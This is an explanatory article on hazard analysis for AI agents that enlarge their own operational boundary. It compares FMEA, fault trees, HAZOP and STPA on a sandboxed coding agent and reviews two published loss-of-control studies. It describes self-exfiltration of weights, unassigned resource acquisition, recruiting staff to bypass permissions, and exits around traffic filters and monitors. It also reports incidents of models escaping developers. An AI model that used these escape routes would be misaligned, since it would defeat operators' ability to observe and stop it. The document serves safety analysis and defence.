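# AI agents that expand their own operational boundary, and hazard analysis that assumes a fixed one

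## System boundaries in hazard analysis and how an agent can enlarge them

Engineers use hazard analysis to find out how a machine, plant or organisation could cause serious harm, preferably before it goes into service. The aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing industries have used it for decades. Researchers have recently begun applying the same methods to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by running code, calling online services and sending messages, often without a person approving each step.

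Every hazard analysis starts with the analyst drawing a system boundary, which separates the system from its environment. The environment is everything outside the boundary that can affect the system or be affected by it. The boundary of a pump or an aircraft mostly stays where the analyst drew it. An AI agent may be able to move its boundary by starting programs on machines that nobody assigned to it, copying itself elsewhere, or getting other agents and people to act for it. If it does, it is unclear how much of the original analysis still applies.

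### What the boundary decides

The system boundary determines how much the analyst has to understand. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual on tracing an unwanted event back to its causes, calls the choice of external boundary "perhaps the most vital decision" in defining a system. It uses a desk telephone to show how that choice depends on the problem. If the bell is too quiet to hear from a remote part of the house, the analyst can draw the boundary at the telephone or not far beyond it. If there is static on the line, the analysis has to include the wiring, the pole and perhaps the local exchange.

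The system boundary also divides responsibility. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, recommends drawing it around the conditions over which the designers have some control, because nobody can fairly hold them responsible for the rest. The designers of a chemical plant can keep toxic chemicals inside the pipes, but they cannot control the wind. They also usually have no say over where people build houses or how well the district has prepared for an emergency, though a local government might. The designers therefore put the plant inside the boundary and treat the wind and the town as surrounding conditions, while the government can draw a wider boundary and consider zoning laws and evacuation.

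Cost is one reason not to draw a very wide boundary just to be safe. The *Fault Tree Handbook* gives the example of someone worried about television reception, who might like to include the state of the ionosphere but would do better to settle for pointing the aerial the right way. Leveson's test of control is another reason, because even if an analyst put every computer on the internet inside the system, the designers would still control almost none of them.

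There is no settled place to draw the system boundary for AI. In the workshop slides *The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils*, safety engineers Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo (2024) ask whether the system of reference is the state, the organisation, the user or the language model. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary around the AI developer's organisation, leaving society outside, and acknowledge that other analysts with the same material would plausibly draw it differently.

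### Losses, hazards and states

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback in a model of who controls what. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, begin it with losses. A loss is an outcome the stakeholders will not accept, such as injury, damage to property or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a system state that, together with worst-case environmental conditions, will lead to a loss. Leveson writes the relation as a sum:

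Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss

At the chemical plant, the release of toxic gas is the hazard, a wind blowing towards the town is the environmental condition, and the deaths are the loss. The release is still a hazard when the wind blows out to sea and nobody is harmed, because a hazard is defined by what it would cause in the worst-case conditions.

In Leveson's usage, a hazard is a state of the system, such as an aircraft flying too close to a mountain. Pilots might call the mountain itself a hazard, but a designer can do something only about the aircraft's distance from it. The main reason for defining hazards as system states is to identify things that the people responsible can prevent.

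The wording also excludes single-component causes. Leveson and Thomas warn that entries such as "brake failure" narrow the search too early. An analyst who starts there will look for broken brakes and may miss the case in which every part works as specified and the car still does not stop. "Aircraft in flight" is also excluded because, although a mid-air collision is impossible without it, an aircraft has to fly to do its job.

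This last exclusion matters for AI agents. A coding agent with internet access is in the state its operator wants, so the hazard has to be narrower, such as the agent holding credentials that nobody issued to it. To define that hazard, the analyst needs an idea of how far the agent's access should extend.

### Three senses of "fixed"

The criticism that hazard analysis assumes a system "fixed at design time" can refer to three assumptions, and AI agents create more problems for some of them than for others.

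A fixed boundary can mean a fixed list of parts. This is the weakest version of the assumption, and hazard analysts often do without it. Leveson and Thomas treat the national airspace as a system that aircraft enter and leave, so its contents change while its boundary stays the same. Parts can also change by failing. The *Fault Tree Handbook* treats a four-engine aircraft that loses an engine as a new system with new landing characteristics. Losing two engines gives six possible systems, one for each pair. An analyst can list all of these systems in advance because the number of engines is known.

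A fixed boundary can also mean a fixed line between system and environment. Ideally, according to the handbook, analysts set the boundaries before the analysis and keep to them throughout, but in practice new information may force a change, which they should record. The handbook also allows for physical boundaries that change over time. After a new operating phase or a design modification, the analyst reviews the boundary and may redraw it. Leveson similarly says that adding a collision avoidance system to an aircraft calls for rethinking the aircraft itself, air traffic control and the wider transport system. In these cases people usually know that a change has happened, which prompts them to do the review.

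The remaining sense concerns what the environment is. A chemical plant's environment consists of conditions that the plant cannot turn into parts of itself. Those conditions may change. Leveson observes that towns tend to grow towards dangerous plants, because people want to live near their jobs or because the land is cheap, but the town remains outside the plant. An agent that gains control of an outside server has come close to turning a surrounding condition into part of itself, because the server now executes the agent's commands.

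This is the assumption that AI agents threaten most directly. Leveson and Thomas, the founders of STPA, come close to stating it when they explain that they built on systems theory because it suits systems that people create on purpose, whose basic design they know and whose changes they control. They contrast it with complexity theory, which researchers developed for natural systems where seemingly independent agents order and reorder themselves. An AI agent that acquires machines on its own initiative is deliberately designed, but in this respect it behaves like those natural systems.

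STPA allows for some self-directed change. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, notes that a controller's responsibilities may be fixed in the design, supplied in real time, or developed and changed by the controller as needed. That covers an agent that revises its own duties. An agent that acquires a new machine to command is harder to analyze because the analyst's diagram contains no box for the machine.

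### How an agent extends its reach

Here, an agent's reach means the machines, accounts, other agents and people through which it can act at a given time. Boundary expansion occurs when the agent's own actions extend its reach beyond what the analysis placed inside the system. It takes three main forms.

Self-exfiltration occurs when a model copies its own weights to a machine outside its operator's control. The weights are the model's learned numerical parameters, and whoever holds them can run the model. For example, a model might upload its weights file from the developer's storage to a server rented under a false name.

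An agent acquires resources when it takes computing power, credentials, accounts or money that nobody assigned to it. For example, an operator might give an agent one machine for a statistics job, and the agent might find the machine slow and start ten more on a company account meant for another team.

Recruitment means that an agent gets other agents, people or outside services to act for it. An agent without permission to send files outside the company could ask a second agent with that permission to send them. It could also pay a freelancer to open an account.

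News reports often confuse escape from a sandbox with self-exfiltration. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the code or agent inside it can reach. According to *But have the weights left the server*, a LessWrong forum post, an agent's weights usually sit on one machine, the program that keeps its task going runs on another, and the code it writes runs on a third. An agent that breaks out of the third machine has extended its reach, but its weights have not moved. The weights are also much harder to reach, because AI laboratories guard the machines that hold them with measures such as limits on outgoing traffic.

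One form can also depend on another. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from Palisade Research, describes self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself, as a process that first needs new computing power. An agent will therefore generally have to acquire resources before it can replicate. Self-replication doesn't require exfiltration, though, because the agent can start the copy on another machine under the operator's control.

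Operators often extend their own systems. When a company connects its agent to a new database, it enlarges the agent's reach, and its safety staff can redo the analysis that afternoon, much as Leveson would have them do for the collision avoidance system. In boundary expansion, the agent makes the change itself, and the safety staff may not know about it. A middle case arises when the operator tells the agent to use whatever machines it needs. The agent then has permission, but if the analyst assumed one machine, the growth still takes the agent outside the analysis. The definition above depends on what the analysis covers, not on what the operator permits.

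### A notation for reach

Three symbols make the rest easier to state. They are this reference's own and do not come from the hazard-analysis literature.

- A(t) is the agent's reach at time t.
- B is the set of machines, accounts, other agents and people that the analyst assumed at design to make up the agent's possible reach.
- C(t) is the set through which the operator can, at time t, both observe the agent's actions and stop them.

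The usual analysis assumes that, at every time t,

A(t) ⊆ B ⊆ C(t)

In words, the agent stays within the boundary the analyst assumed, and the operator can see and halt everything inside it. The requirement that the operator be able to do both comes from control engineering. According to Leveson and Thomas, controlling a process requires being able both to determine its current state and to affect it.

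For example, an analyst might give a software-repair agent a sandbox and a code repository, so B has two members, and at the start A(t) has the same two. The operator can watch and shut down both, along with the company's cloud account, so C(t) has three. If the agent starts using the cloud account, A(t) extends beyond B but stays inside C(t). The hazard analysis did not cover the account, but the operator can still shut it down. If the agent then places a copy of itself on a stranger's server, A(t) extends beyond C(t) as well.

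Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher quoted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration*, offers a rule of thumb for whether you control a model: "is the model running on your servers." Once it runs elsewhere, the operator can write to the administrators of the other machine, but they may refuse to help or not answer. Copies and backups are easy to make and very hard to track down. According to the Palisade paper, an agent that spreads by itself likewise can't be contained at a single point, because every copy has to be disabled.

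Being outside C(t) is still a weaker condition than most official definitions of loss of control require. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), describes systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". C(t) belongs to one operator, so even when a copy is outside it, the stranger might notice the copy and delete it.

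C(t) can also fall short when no copy of the agent has left the developer's premises. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they were on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. An agent can also escape C(t) while staying inside B, by working unnoticed on machines that the analyst included. Robert Wiblin, summarising a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, writes that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments. If one ran on a developer's own machines, B would be accurate but would not lie inside C(t).

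### The challenge to a fixed boundary

With these terms the objection to ordinary hazard analysis is short:

1. The analysis covers B, and treats everything outside B as surrounding conditions.
2. The agent can change A(t) by its own actions, and so can bring into its reach things that lie outside B.
3. Once it has done so, whether a loss follows may depend on the state of those things, which the analyst did not describe as parts of the system.
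4. The analysis may therefore be silent about the states that matter most.

Step 1 is close to a definition. Step 2 is a factual claim about particular agents in particular settings, which incidents and experiments may or may not support. Steps 3 and 4 need the word "may" because leaving B does not always lead to harm. For example, an agent that borrows a spare machine to finish a calculation sooner has left B, but probably nothing bad will happen as a result.

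The missing states may matter most because making a system safer inside the boundary can leave most of the remaining risk outside it. The *Fault Tree Handbook* illustrates this with an example unrelated to AI. Suppose events inside the boundary have a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and events just outside it have a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Ignoring the outside events seems harmless. The designers then add a backup inside the boundary, so that two independent failures must coincide, and the probability of the inside events falls to 1 in 1,000,000. The probability of the outside events is still 1 in 10,000, so the system is about a hundred times less safe than calculated. An agent can make this worse, because the probability of the outside events may rise as its reach grows.

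One reply is to list the breach itself as a hazard. Leveson and Thomas include "Nuclear power plant releases dangerous materials" among their sample hazards, and an analyst could similarly write that the agent's reach extends beyond boundary B. The analyst could then look for causes of the crossing and impose constraints, as with any other system state, without mapping the world beyond the boundary, just as a plant designer doesn't need to forecast the wind to treat a release as a hazard.

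The other reply is to enforce the boundary so that step 2 is never true. Carlucci and colleagues assume as background that a developer has some combination of sandboxes, segmented networks, limits on outgoing traffic, and rules requiring several people to approve access to the weights. If such measures keep A(t) inside B at all times, an analysis of B covers everything the agent can act through.

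## One sandboxed agent examined with four hazard methods

The damage a moving boundary does to a hazard analysis depends partly on the method. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from parts that break, fault tree analysis from an outcome to avoid, a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) from flows that depart from their purpose, and STPA from commands. This section applies all four to the same small system to show how they differ. The system is an illustration, and its probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic.

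### The example system

A company uses a coding agent to repair its software. The agent works in a sandbox, a single isolated machine that it controls through a shell (a text interface for running programs). The sandbox has two connections to the rest of the company. A shared package service supplies software libraries to the sandbox and to most of the company's other machines. A ticket queue lets the agent post questions, which staff read and answer.

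An operator reads the agent's logs and can send a stop command that shuts down the sandbox. A filter blocks network traffic from the sandbox to anywhere except the package service and the queue, and a monitor raises an alarm if the agent does something odd. The model's weights are on a separate machine that the sandbox does not need to contact.

In the earlier notation, B contains the sandbox, the package service and the ticket queue. The analyst has not included the people who read the queue or the other machines the package service supplies.

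### FMEA: starting from the parts

In an FMEA, the analyst lists the components, writes down the ways each can fail, and works forward from each failure to its effect on the system. The worksheet in the *Fault Tree Handbook* also has columns for each component's failure probability and for the percentage of its failures that occur in each way. A failure is "critical" if it brings down the system by itself.

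The handbook's worked example has two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If any amplifier failure brought down the system, the system's chance of failing would be about 2 in 1,000. But 90% of the failures leave an amplifier "open", which does no harm while the other one works. Only the other 10% are critical, so the system's chance of failing falls to 2 in 10,000.

Three rows for the coding agent might look like this. The probability columns are missing because the company has no failure records.

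| Component | Failure mode | Effect on the system | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic filter | Lets through a connection it should block | The agent can reach an outside machine | Yes |
| Package service | Accepts uploads from the sandbox | Files can leave the sandbox | Yes |
| Ticket queue | Delivers tickets late | Staff answer late and repairs slow down | No |

The worksheet covers self-exfiltration only if the analyst also lists the machine that holds the weights and the ways its protection can fail. It covers resource acquisition only when a component has to fail first, as in the top row. If a programmer has left a working password in the code that the agent is repairing, the agent could use it to log in to another machine while every component worked as specified.

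The worksheet covers recruitment least well. The agent might post a ticket asking for a second machine, and a member of staff might set one up. The ticket queue would have worked as intended, and the only queue failure on the worksheet is listed as non-critical.

The analyst could treat the agent itself as a component with the failure mode "acts outside its task". The handbook does something similar with the amplifiers' 28 rarer failure modes, which it groups as "other" and counts as critical out of caution. Counting the agent's failure mode as critical for the same reason would be reasonable, but it wouldn't identify anything for the company to fix.

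FMEA also takes faults one at a time. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an update of the 1981 manual, notes that the method does not consider combinations of faults. The worksheet would therefore miss a case in which the filter lets a connection through while the monitor is down.

### Fault tree analysis: starting from the outcome

A fault tree can represent that combination. The analyst starts with an unwanted "top event", writes down its immediate causes, then the causes of those, and stops at basic events that need no further explanation. Gates join each event to its causes. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, while an AND gate means all of them have to occur.

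NASA divides fault tree analysis into eight steps: set the objective, define the top event, define the scope, choose the level of detail, agree on ground rules, build the tree, evaluate it, and interpret the results. Analysts set the boundary when they define the scope, and the finished tree is a "snapshot" of one configuration with one boundary.

For the coding agent, let the top event be "agent reaches an outside host" at some point in a year. The analyst finds two exits and joins them with an OR gate:

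- Exit 1: a connection gets past the traffic filter, with a yearly chance of 0.01.
- Exit 2: a connection gets out through the package service, with a yearly chance of 0.01.

If the exits are independent, the chance that neither opens is 0.99 × 0.99, so the chance of the top event is

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199

Now suppose there is an exit that the analyst missed. A member of staff answering a ticket might run the agent's program on an ordinary office machine with open internet access. If the yearly chance of this is 0.05, the true figure is

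1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.0689

This is about three and a half times the calculated risk. As with the added backup in the *Fault Tree Handbook*'s example, the gap grows if the company improves only what it has analyzed. If it cuts the probability of each known exit to 0.001, the calculated risk falls to 0.0020, but the true risk falls only to 0.0519, 26 times the calculated risk.

Any fault tree can leave out a cause because, as NASA says, it includes only the faults the analyst judges realistic. With an agent, there is a particular reason to expect missing causes. NASA's handbook distinguishes errors of omission, such as an astronaut failing to carry out a step in a procedure, from errors of commission, such as doing something else instead. Analysts generally leave errors of commission out of fault trees because it is hard to set limits on the actions a person might take and to estimate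 their probabilities. Boundary expansion is mostly commission, as in the missed exit, where the agent asked for something and a person did it.

#### When controls share a service

The calculation also assumed that the exits were independent, which matters little for an OR gate. If one cause always opened both exits together, the result would be 0.01 instead of 0.0199.

It matters much more for an AND gate. Suppose the analyst got the 0.01 for Exit 1 by multiplying a 0.1 chance that the filter misses a connection during the year by a 0.1 chance that the monitor then fails to raise the alarm in time. This is valid only if a filter failure doesn't change the monitor's chance of failing. But both controls get their software from the package service, so one bad update could disable them together.

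If 30% of the filter's failures come from a shared cause of this kind, the monitor fails in all of those cases and in a tenth of the rest. The chance of both failing is then

0.1 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.037

which is nearly four times the original 0.01. The effect is larger when there are more backups. In NASA's example, three components each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, so the chance of all three failing independently is one in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, the chance rises to about 1 in 100,000.

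The standard remedy is to add the shared cause to the tree as a separate event, which an analyst can do after noticing the package service. Estimating the probability of that event is harder. Shared causes in machinery, such as vibration, damp or a batch of weak metal, occur regardless of how much damage they would do. An agent looking for a way out might target the package service because so much depends on it. The *STPA Handbook* argues that failure probabilities make sense only for events that follow a statistical pattern, and that software and humans do not satisfy this assumption.

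Fault trees also have trouble representing access that grows. An agent might use a password to enter a machine, find more passwords there, and use them to enter more machines. In a tree, this would make "agent gains access" one of its own causes. NASA's rule for feedback is to cut such loops so that no event appears beneath itself. The tree can therefore include the first machine, but it can't represent how access to that machine leads to access to fifty.

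Self-exfiltration fits the method fairly well, since the analyst can make it a top event that requires both access to the weights and a route out. The first step of resource acquisition fits too. The analyst did not think of recruitment, so it is missing from this analysis, because the method relies on the analyst to supply it.

### HAZOP: starting from the flows

In a HAZOP, the team takes each flow in the design, writes down its purpose, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". Each guide word suggests a way the flow could depart from that purpose. The team then looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. Because the analysis starts from a deviation, the team can identify hazards even when nothing has broken.

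| Flow and its purpose | Guide word | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages travel from the service to the sandbox | Reverse | Files travel from the sandbox to the service | The agent's files reach other company machines |
| The agent starts programs on the sandbox machine | More | The agent starts programs on additional machines | The agent uses computing power nobody assigned to it |
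| The agent posts questions for staff | Other than | The agent posts requests for staff to do things | Staff do for the agent what it has no permission to do |

The middle row is resource acquisition, and the bottom row is recruitment, which the FMEA missed. For self-exfiltration, the team would add the flow of weights from storage to the machine that runs the model. Applying the guide word "as well as" to that flow raises the possibility that the weights might also go somewhere else.

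HAZOP depends on each flow having a definite purpose. Carlucci and colleagues decided against using it in their study of AI loss of control because it assumes well-defined process steps with a clear design intent, rather than a system that may be working against its designers. The shell's purpose, running whatever commands the agent types, is so broad that hardly any command counts as a deviation.

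The team also takes its flows from the design. Once the agent has started a program on a second machine, that machine has its own connections, and the team hasn't written down what they are for. The HAZOP can identify the step out of the sandbox but can't easily follow the agent further.

### STPA: starting from the commands

STPA has four steps. The analyst defines the losses, hazards and constraints, draws a control structure showing who commands what and what feedback they receive, looks for unsafe commands, and works out how each could happen.

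For the coding agent, two losses will do:

- L-1: theft of company data or model weights.
- L-2: loss of control over company infrastructure.

The hazard is:

- H-1: The agent can act through something its operator cannot stop. [L-1, L-2]

This meets the *STPA Handbook*'s criteria for a hazard. The handbook also tells analysts to avoid the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the word hides the condition that makes the state dangerous. The condition stated here is that A(t) has grown beyond C(t), the set of things the operator can both observe and stop.

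The analyst gets the first safety constraint by inverting the hazard:

- SC-1: The agent must not be able to act through anything its operator cannot stop. [H-1]

The handbook also provides for constraints that apply once a hazard has occurred, in the form "if the hazard occurs, then" something must happen to prevent or reduce a loss. For the agent this gives:

- SC-2: If the agent can act through something its operator cannot stop, then the operator must detect this and limit what the agent can do there. [H-1]

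The next step is to draw the control structure, with the operator at the top. The operator sends the agent tasks, permissions and the stop command, and the agent sends commands to the sandbox machine. Logs and alarms go back to the operator. This structure can be drawn without assuming that commands will be obeyed, which is useful because the agent might disobey them.

Staff are harder to place in the diagram. The handbook distinguishes control from the ability to trigger a response. A pilot who declares an emergency can make air traffic control react but has no authority over it. By that standard, the agent's tickets are information, not commands, even when staff do everything the tickets request. The handbook says that confusing the two rarely affects the results, because a problem missed in the analysis of commands will turn up later in the analysis of feedback. That is plausible here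 if the diagram includes the staff.

#### Unsafe commands

The handbook lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The controller doesn't give it when it is needed, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. A command that is too weak falls under the heading of giving it when it causes a hazard. Each entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the circumstances and the hazard. For the stop command:

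| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The operator does not give the stop command when the agent is trying to reach an outside machine. [H-1] |
| Given too late | UCA-2: The operator gives the stop command after the agent has started a program on an outside machine. [H-1] |
| Given, but insufficient | UCA-3: The operator gives a stop command that reaches only the sandbox when copies of the agent are running elsewhere. [H-1] |

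*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) shows how to turn entries like these into requirements that a named controller "shall" or "shall not" give a command in stated circumstances. UCA-1 becomes "The operator shall give the stop command when the agent tries to reach an outside machine." Meeting the requirement from UCA-3 would take a stop command that reaches every copy, which the company may not have built.

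The last step explains how each unsafe action could happen. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts the explanations into four classes according to where in the control loop the trouble lies. For a late or ineffective stop:

1. The operator sees the alarm but waits for a manager's approval.
2. The alarm reaches the operator half an hour late.
3. The operator sends the command promptly, but it never arrives because it travels through the package service, which is down.
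4. The command arrives, but the sandbox leaves one of the agent's programs running.

In the first case nothing has broken, so a failure-based method could easily miss it. Thomas illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs vibrated as they unfolded during descent. The sensors reported the vibration as a touchdown, and the computer shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Each part did what its designers had specified. According to Thomas, the software lacked a requirement that would have prevented the shutdown, and the safety assessment, which relied on failure-based methods including fault trees, missed the gap.

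Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, associate FMEA with failures that are not dangerous, STPA with dangers that involve no failure, and fault trees and HAZOP with dangerous failures. HAZOP did better than that in the agent example, where it found recruitment even though no part had failed. The *STPA Handbook* claims that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and many more. STPA's developers wrote the handbook, so that claim deserves some caution.

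The handbook also describes its four types of unsafe action as provably complete, but this can be true only of the commands in the diagram. The analyst applies the four types to each of those commands, so the analysis omits any command that the agent later sends to a machine missing from the diagram.

H-1 covers self-exfiltration directly, since the operator cannot stop a model running on a stranger's server. It covers recruitment when the recruited person keeps helping after the operator shuts down the agent. It does not cover all resource acquisition. A company cloud account that the operator can still close lies inside C(t), so the analyst needs a second hazard, such as "the agent uses a resource that nobody assigned to it".

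### What listing the breach achieves

A defender of ordinary hazard analysis can argue that H-1 solves the problem. The exit missing from the fault tree no longer undermines the analysis in the same way, because the hazardous state is the same whether the agent reaches an outside host through a helpful colleague or a faulty filter.

H-1 also leads to practical work. In the *STPA Handbook*, an aircraft's brake controller is responsible for preventing skids, so it must detect them, which requires wheel-speed readings. Similarly, to stop every copy of the agent, the operator needs to know where the copies are, which requires reports from every machine that could run one. The company can check before deployment whether those reports exist. If they don't, a few days' work has revealed a serious gap.

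The difficulty begins with SC-2. In the handbook's example of such a constraint, if two aircraft come too close together, someone must detect the violation and prevent a collision. There are still two aircraft, two crews and one air traffic control centre after the violation, with the same radios, so the analyst can use the original diagram to work out which commands would now be unsafe.

If the agent breaches its sandbox, the diagram changes. Suppose the agent has placed a working copy of itself on a server that a small shop rents from a hosting company. The shop and the hosting company can stop the copy, but the operator can only ask them to. The copy can send commands to the server and to anything the server controls, which might be a customer database or nothing important. The operator receives no logs. An analyst working before deployment could not have named these controllers, listed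 their commands or described their feedback, and STPA requires all of that to identify unsafe actions.

The analyst can start without the details. The handbook encourages analysts to begin with abstract, incomplete diagrams, and says that one controller, one command and one controlled process are enough. So the analyst could draw a box marked "owner of outside machine" with the command "shut down the copy". This would help show that the company should have emergency contacts at the large hosting firms and a way to prove that a suspicious program is its agent. But the box does not show what the machine controls, which may determine whether the breach is a nuisance or a disaster. It also represents only one owner of one machine, and the agent may already have moved on to others.

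Drawing every possible diagram in advance soon becomes impractical. If the agent could reach any combination of 20 company machines, the analyst would need 2²⁰ diagrams, or just over a million. The company has a list of its machines, so the analyst could make this manageable by grouping similar ones, but there is no such list for machines outside the company.

The analyst could instead redo the hazard analysis after the breach. STPA is iterative, and some newer methods update the analysis while the system is running. But someone has to notice the breach first, and the agent's reach has to stay the same long enough for the new diagram to be accurate.

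### What a wider boundary achieves

Alternatively, the analyst could draw the boundary around the whole company from the start, instead of around the sandbox. The analysis would then include the package service's maintainers and the staff who read tickets, and could assign duties to both. The maintainers must reject uploads from the sandbox. Staff must not create accounts or run programs at the agent's request without the operator's approval. The rule for staff directly addresses the exit that the fault tree left out, and it requires very little of the company.

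This is a strong argument for drawing the boundary around the whole company rather than just the sandbox, but it doesn't show that the boundary can keep growing until nothing is left outside. The next expansion would include hosting companies, freelancers and the owners of every machine connected to the internet. An analyst could write that the owner of any machine running a copy must shut it down, but most of those owners have never heard of the company and would not receive the instruction.

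Carlucci and colleagues face a version of this problem in their analysis of an AI developer. They leave society out because combining the two levels would make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements". They partly want to keep different kinds of loss separate. If a model is stolen, the developer loses property, while society may face the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology.

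A government might manage a wider boundary than a company can. It could require hosting companies to shut down runaway agents on request, because it knows who those companies are and has authority over them. Those companies could then carry out SC-2 on a large share of outside machines. The requirement would not cover a server in another jurisdiction or a private computer whose owner doesn't know the agent is there.

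## Two published analyses of AI loss of control and where they drew the line

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues drew a company-wide boundary like the one considered for the coding agent. Their system was an entire AI developer whose own staff use an advanced coding agent. Six months earlier, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) had analyzed a much smaller system, a single control loop with the AI inside it. Neither group set out to study boundary expansion, and how much of it their work covers depends on choices they made mostly to keep the analysis manageable.

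### An AI developer as one system

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to internal code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. An agent that took over a stranger's server but left the company's own systems alone would not clearly meet this definition.

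The developer in the study is generic. The researchers reconstructed it from published safety frameworks, reports on particular models, and legislation, and they don't claim that any real company works exactly this way. They list six losses and concentrate on two (the labels here are theirs, and differ from those in the sandbox example):

- L-1: the company loses intellectual property or other confidential information.
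- L-6: people are no longer in control of the company's own infrastructure or code.

They consider L-6 the more distinctive of the two. An agent that can edit code and influence how the company trains and tests its models could gradually erode human control without a dramatic failure that anyone would notice.

They also assume that the developer has reasonable security, and look for the risks that remain. Besides the sandboxes and network limits mentioned earlier, this baseline includes automated monitors that flag suspicious sessions, a small team that examines some of those sessions, human review of code before it enters the shared codebase, and human approval for unusual commands. A flagged session takes about 30 minutes to reach a person, and the team can review only tens of them a week.

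The assumed security is meant to resist non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not skilled insiders or governments. A capable agent that has legitimate access and knows the company's code arguably has more in common with the skilled insider, which significantly limits the protection the baseline can provide.

### Reasons for setting aside the older methods

Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP before choosing newer methods. They object that a fault tree traces an accident to failed parts and assumes an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They consider FMEA less suited to risks that come from how components interact. They also object that HAZOP assumes a clear design intent and no adversary.

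They also rejected numerical estimates. Analysts of cyberattacks can break an attack into standard steps and draw on decades of records, but loss of control has no agreed steps, and no catastrophic case has yet occurred from which to estimate a frequency. Tests of whether a model is inclined to cause loss of control are also too immature to provide estimates.

These reasons are more convincing for gradual erosion than for boundary expansion. An agent starting its first program on an outside machine is a definite event, so it can be the top event of a fault tree. HAZOP also identified recruitment in the sandbox example, which suggests that it can be useful even when its assumptions don't fully hold. However, the researchers' case for other methods doesn't depend on the older ones being useless, and the three they chose cover different areas.

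### STECA and the authority to contract a deployment

Systems-theoretic early concept analysis, or STECA, is a way of looking for hazards before a detailed design exists. Fleming (2015) introduced it in an MIT thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, and demonstrated it on a concept that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. The analyst starts with a concept of operations, a document describing how people intend to run a future system, and turns it into a model of who controls what. Fleming and Leveson (2016), in *Early Concept Development and Safety Analysis of Future Transportation Systems*, say the method should expose undocumented assumptions, among other things.

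AI developers don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. In a first pass, they recorded each controller, command, controlled process and feedback channel, and marked whatever the sources left out. In a second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblower accounts, and judged each requirement supported, violated or unknown.

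The first pass produced about 50 items across 21 control relationships. The public sources give plenty of detail about monitoring and access controls, but much less about who sets the policies these controls enforce. For example, they describe sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but don't identify anyone responsible for keeping the underlying rules up to date.

One finding is that the published frameworks name an executive who may expand a deployment by authorising temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. They also mention pausing, restricting or rerouting the model if confidence in it drops, but they don't name anyone with the authority to do this.

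This finding covers only the power to cut back a deployment that is already running, which has no named owner. The researchers' table does list the executive as making scaling decisions, which include authorising or restricting deployment scope. They also say that such an owner may exist inside a company without appearing in public documents.

The gap still matters for boundary expansion, because someone has to cut the agent off after it has extended its reach. A more directly relevant gap is that the sources name no owner for the policy governing a model's access to internal resources, even though the concept of operations notes that this access can grow over the model's working life. If nobody tracks what the agent is allowed to reach, it becomes hard to tell when it has gone further.

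### A hazard for models that outgrow their safeguards

For the STPA part of the study, the control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The agent is also something the other two control. At the bottom is the company's codebase. The researchers identify eight hazards and use one, H-4, as their main illustration:

- H-4: the safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy.
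- SC-4a: the safeguards must always be adequate for the model's capabilities and autonomy.
- SC-4b: if the model exceeds what the safeguards can handle, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they cover.

H-4 allows for a system that changes after the analysis, which is an advantage over a hazard tied to one version of the model. But it only describes changes in what the model can do, and an agent's reach can grow while its abilities stay the same, as when an old model finds a forgotten password. SC-4b also requires that someone be able to restrict the model after the mismatch appears. That is possible while the agent remains inside C(t), the set of things its operator can both observe and stop. A copy on a stranger's server would be outside C(t), so the operator could not restrict it.

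One of the less prominent hazards, H-1, comes closer. It is an AI system holding technical permissions that its task doesn't require. One of the constraints for H-1 applies after the agent has used those permissions and caused a loss. It requires revoking any credentials the agent derived from them and removing accounts or services the agent created. This amounts to a clean-up procedure for resource acquisition, and it assumes that the company can find the accounts and has the authority to remove them.

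Parts of boundary expansion also appear in the explanations for unsafe commands. The researchers used a language model to generate roughly 250 scenarios, checked them, and had another instance of the model group them into a few dozen general types. In one type, the agent keeps access that the company has formally withdrawn. In another, programs that the agent started keep running after the agent has stopped. In a third, the agent is in a location its controller doesn't know about, but the company's infrastructure moved it there.

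An analyst can use these to explain how a stop command might fail inside the company, but none of the eight hazards is the agent acting from outside it.

### FRAM and ordinary variation

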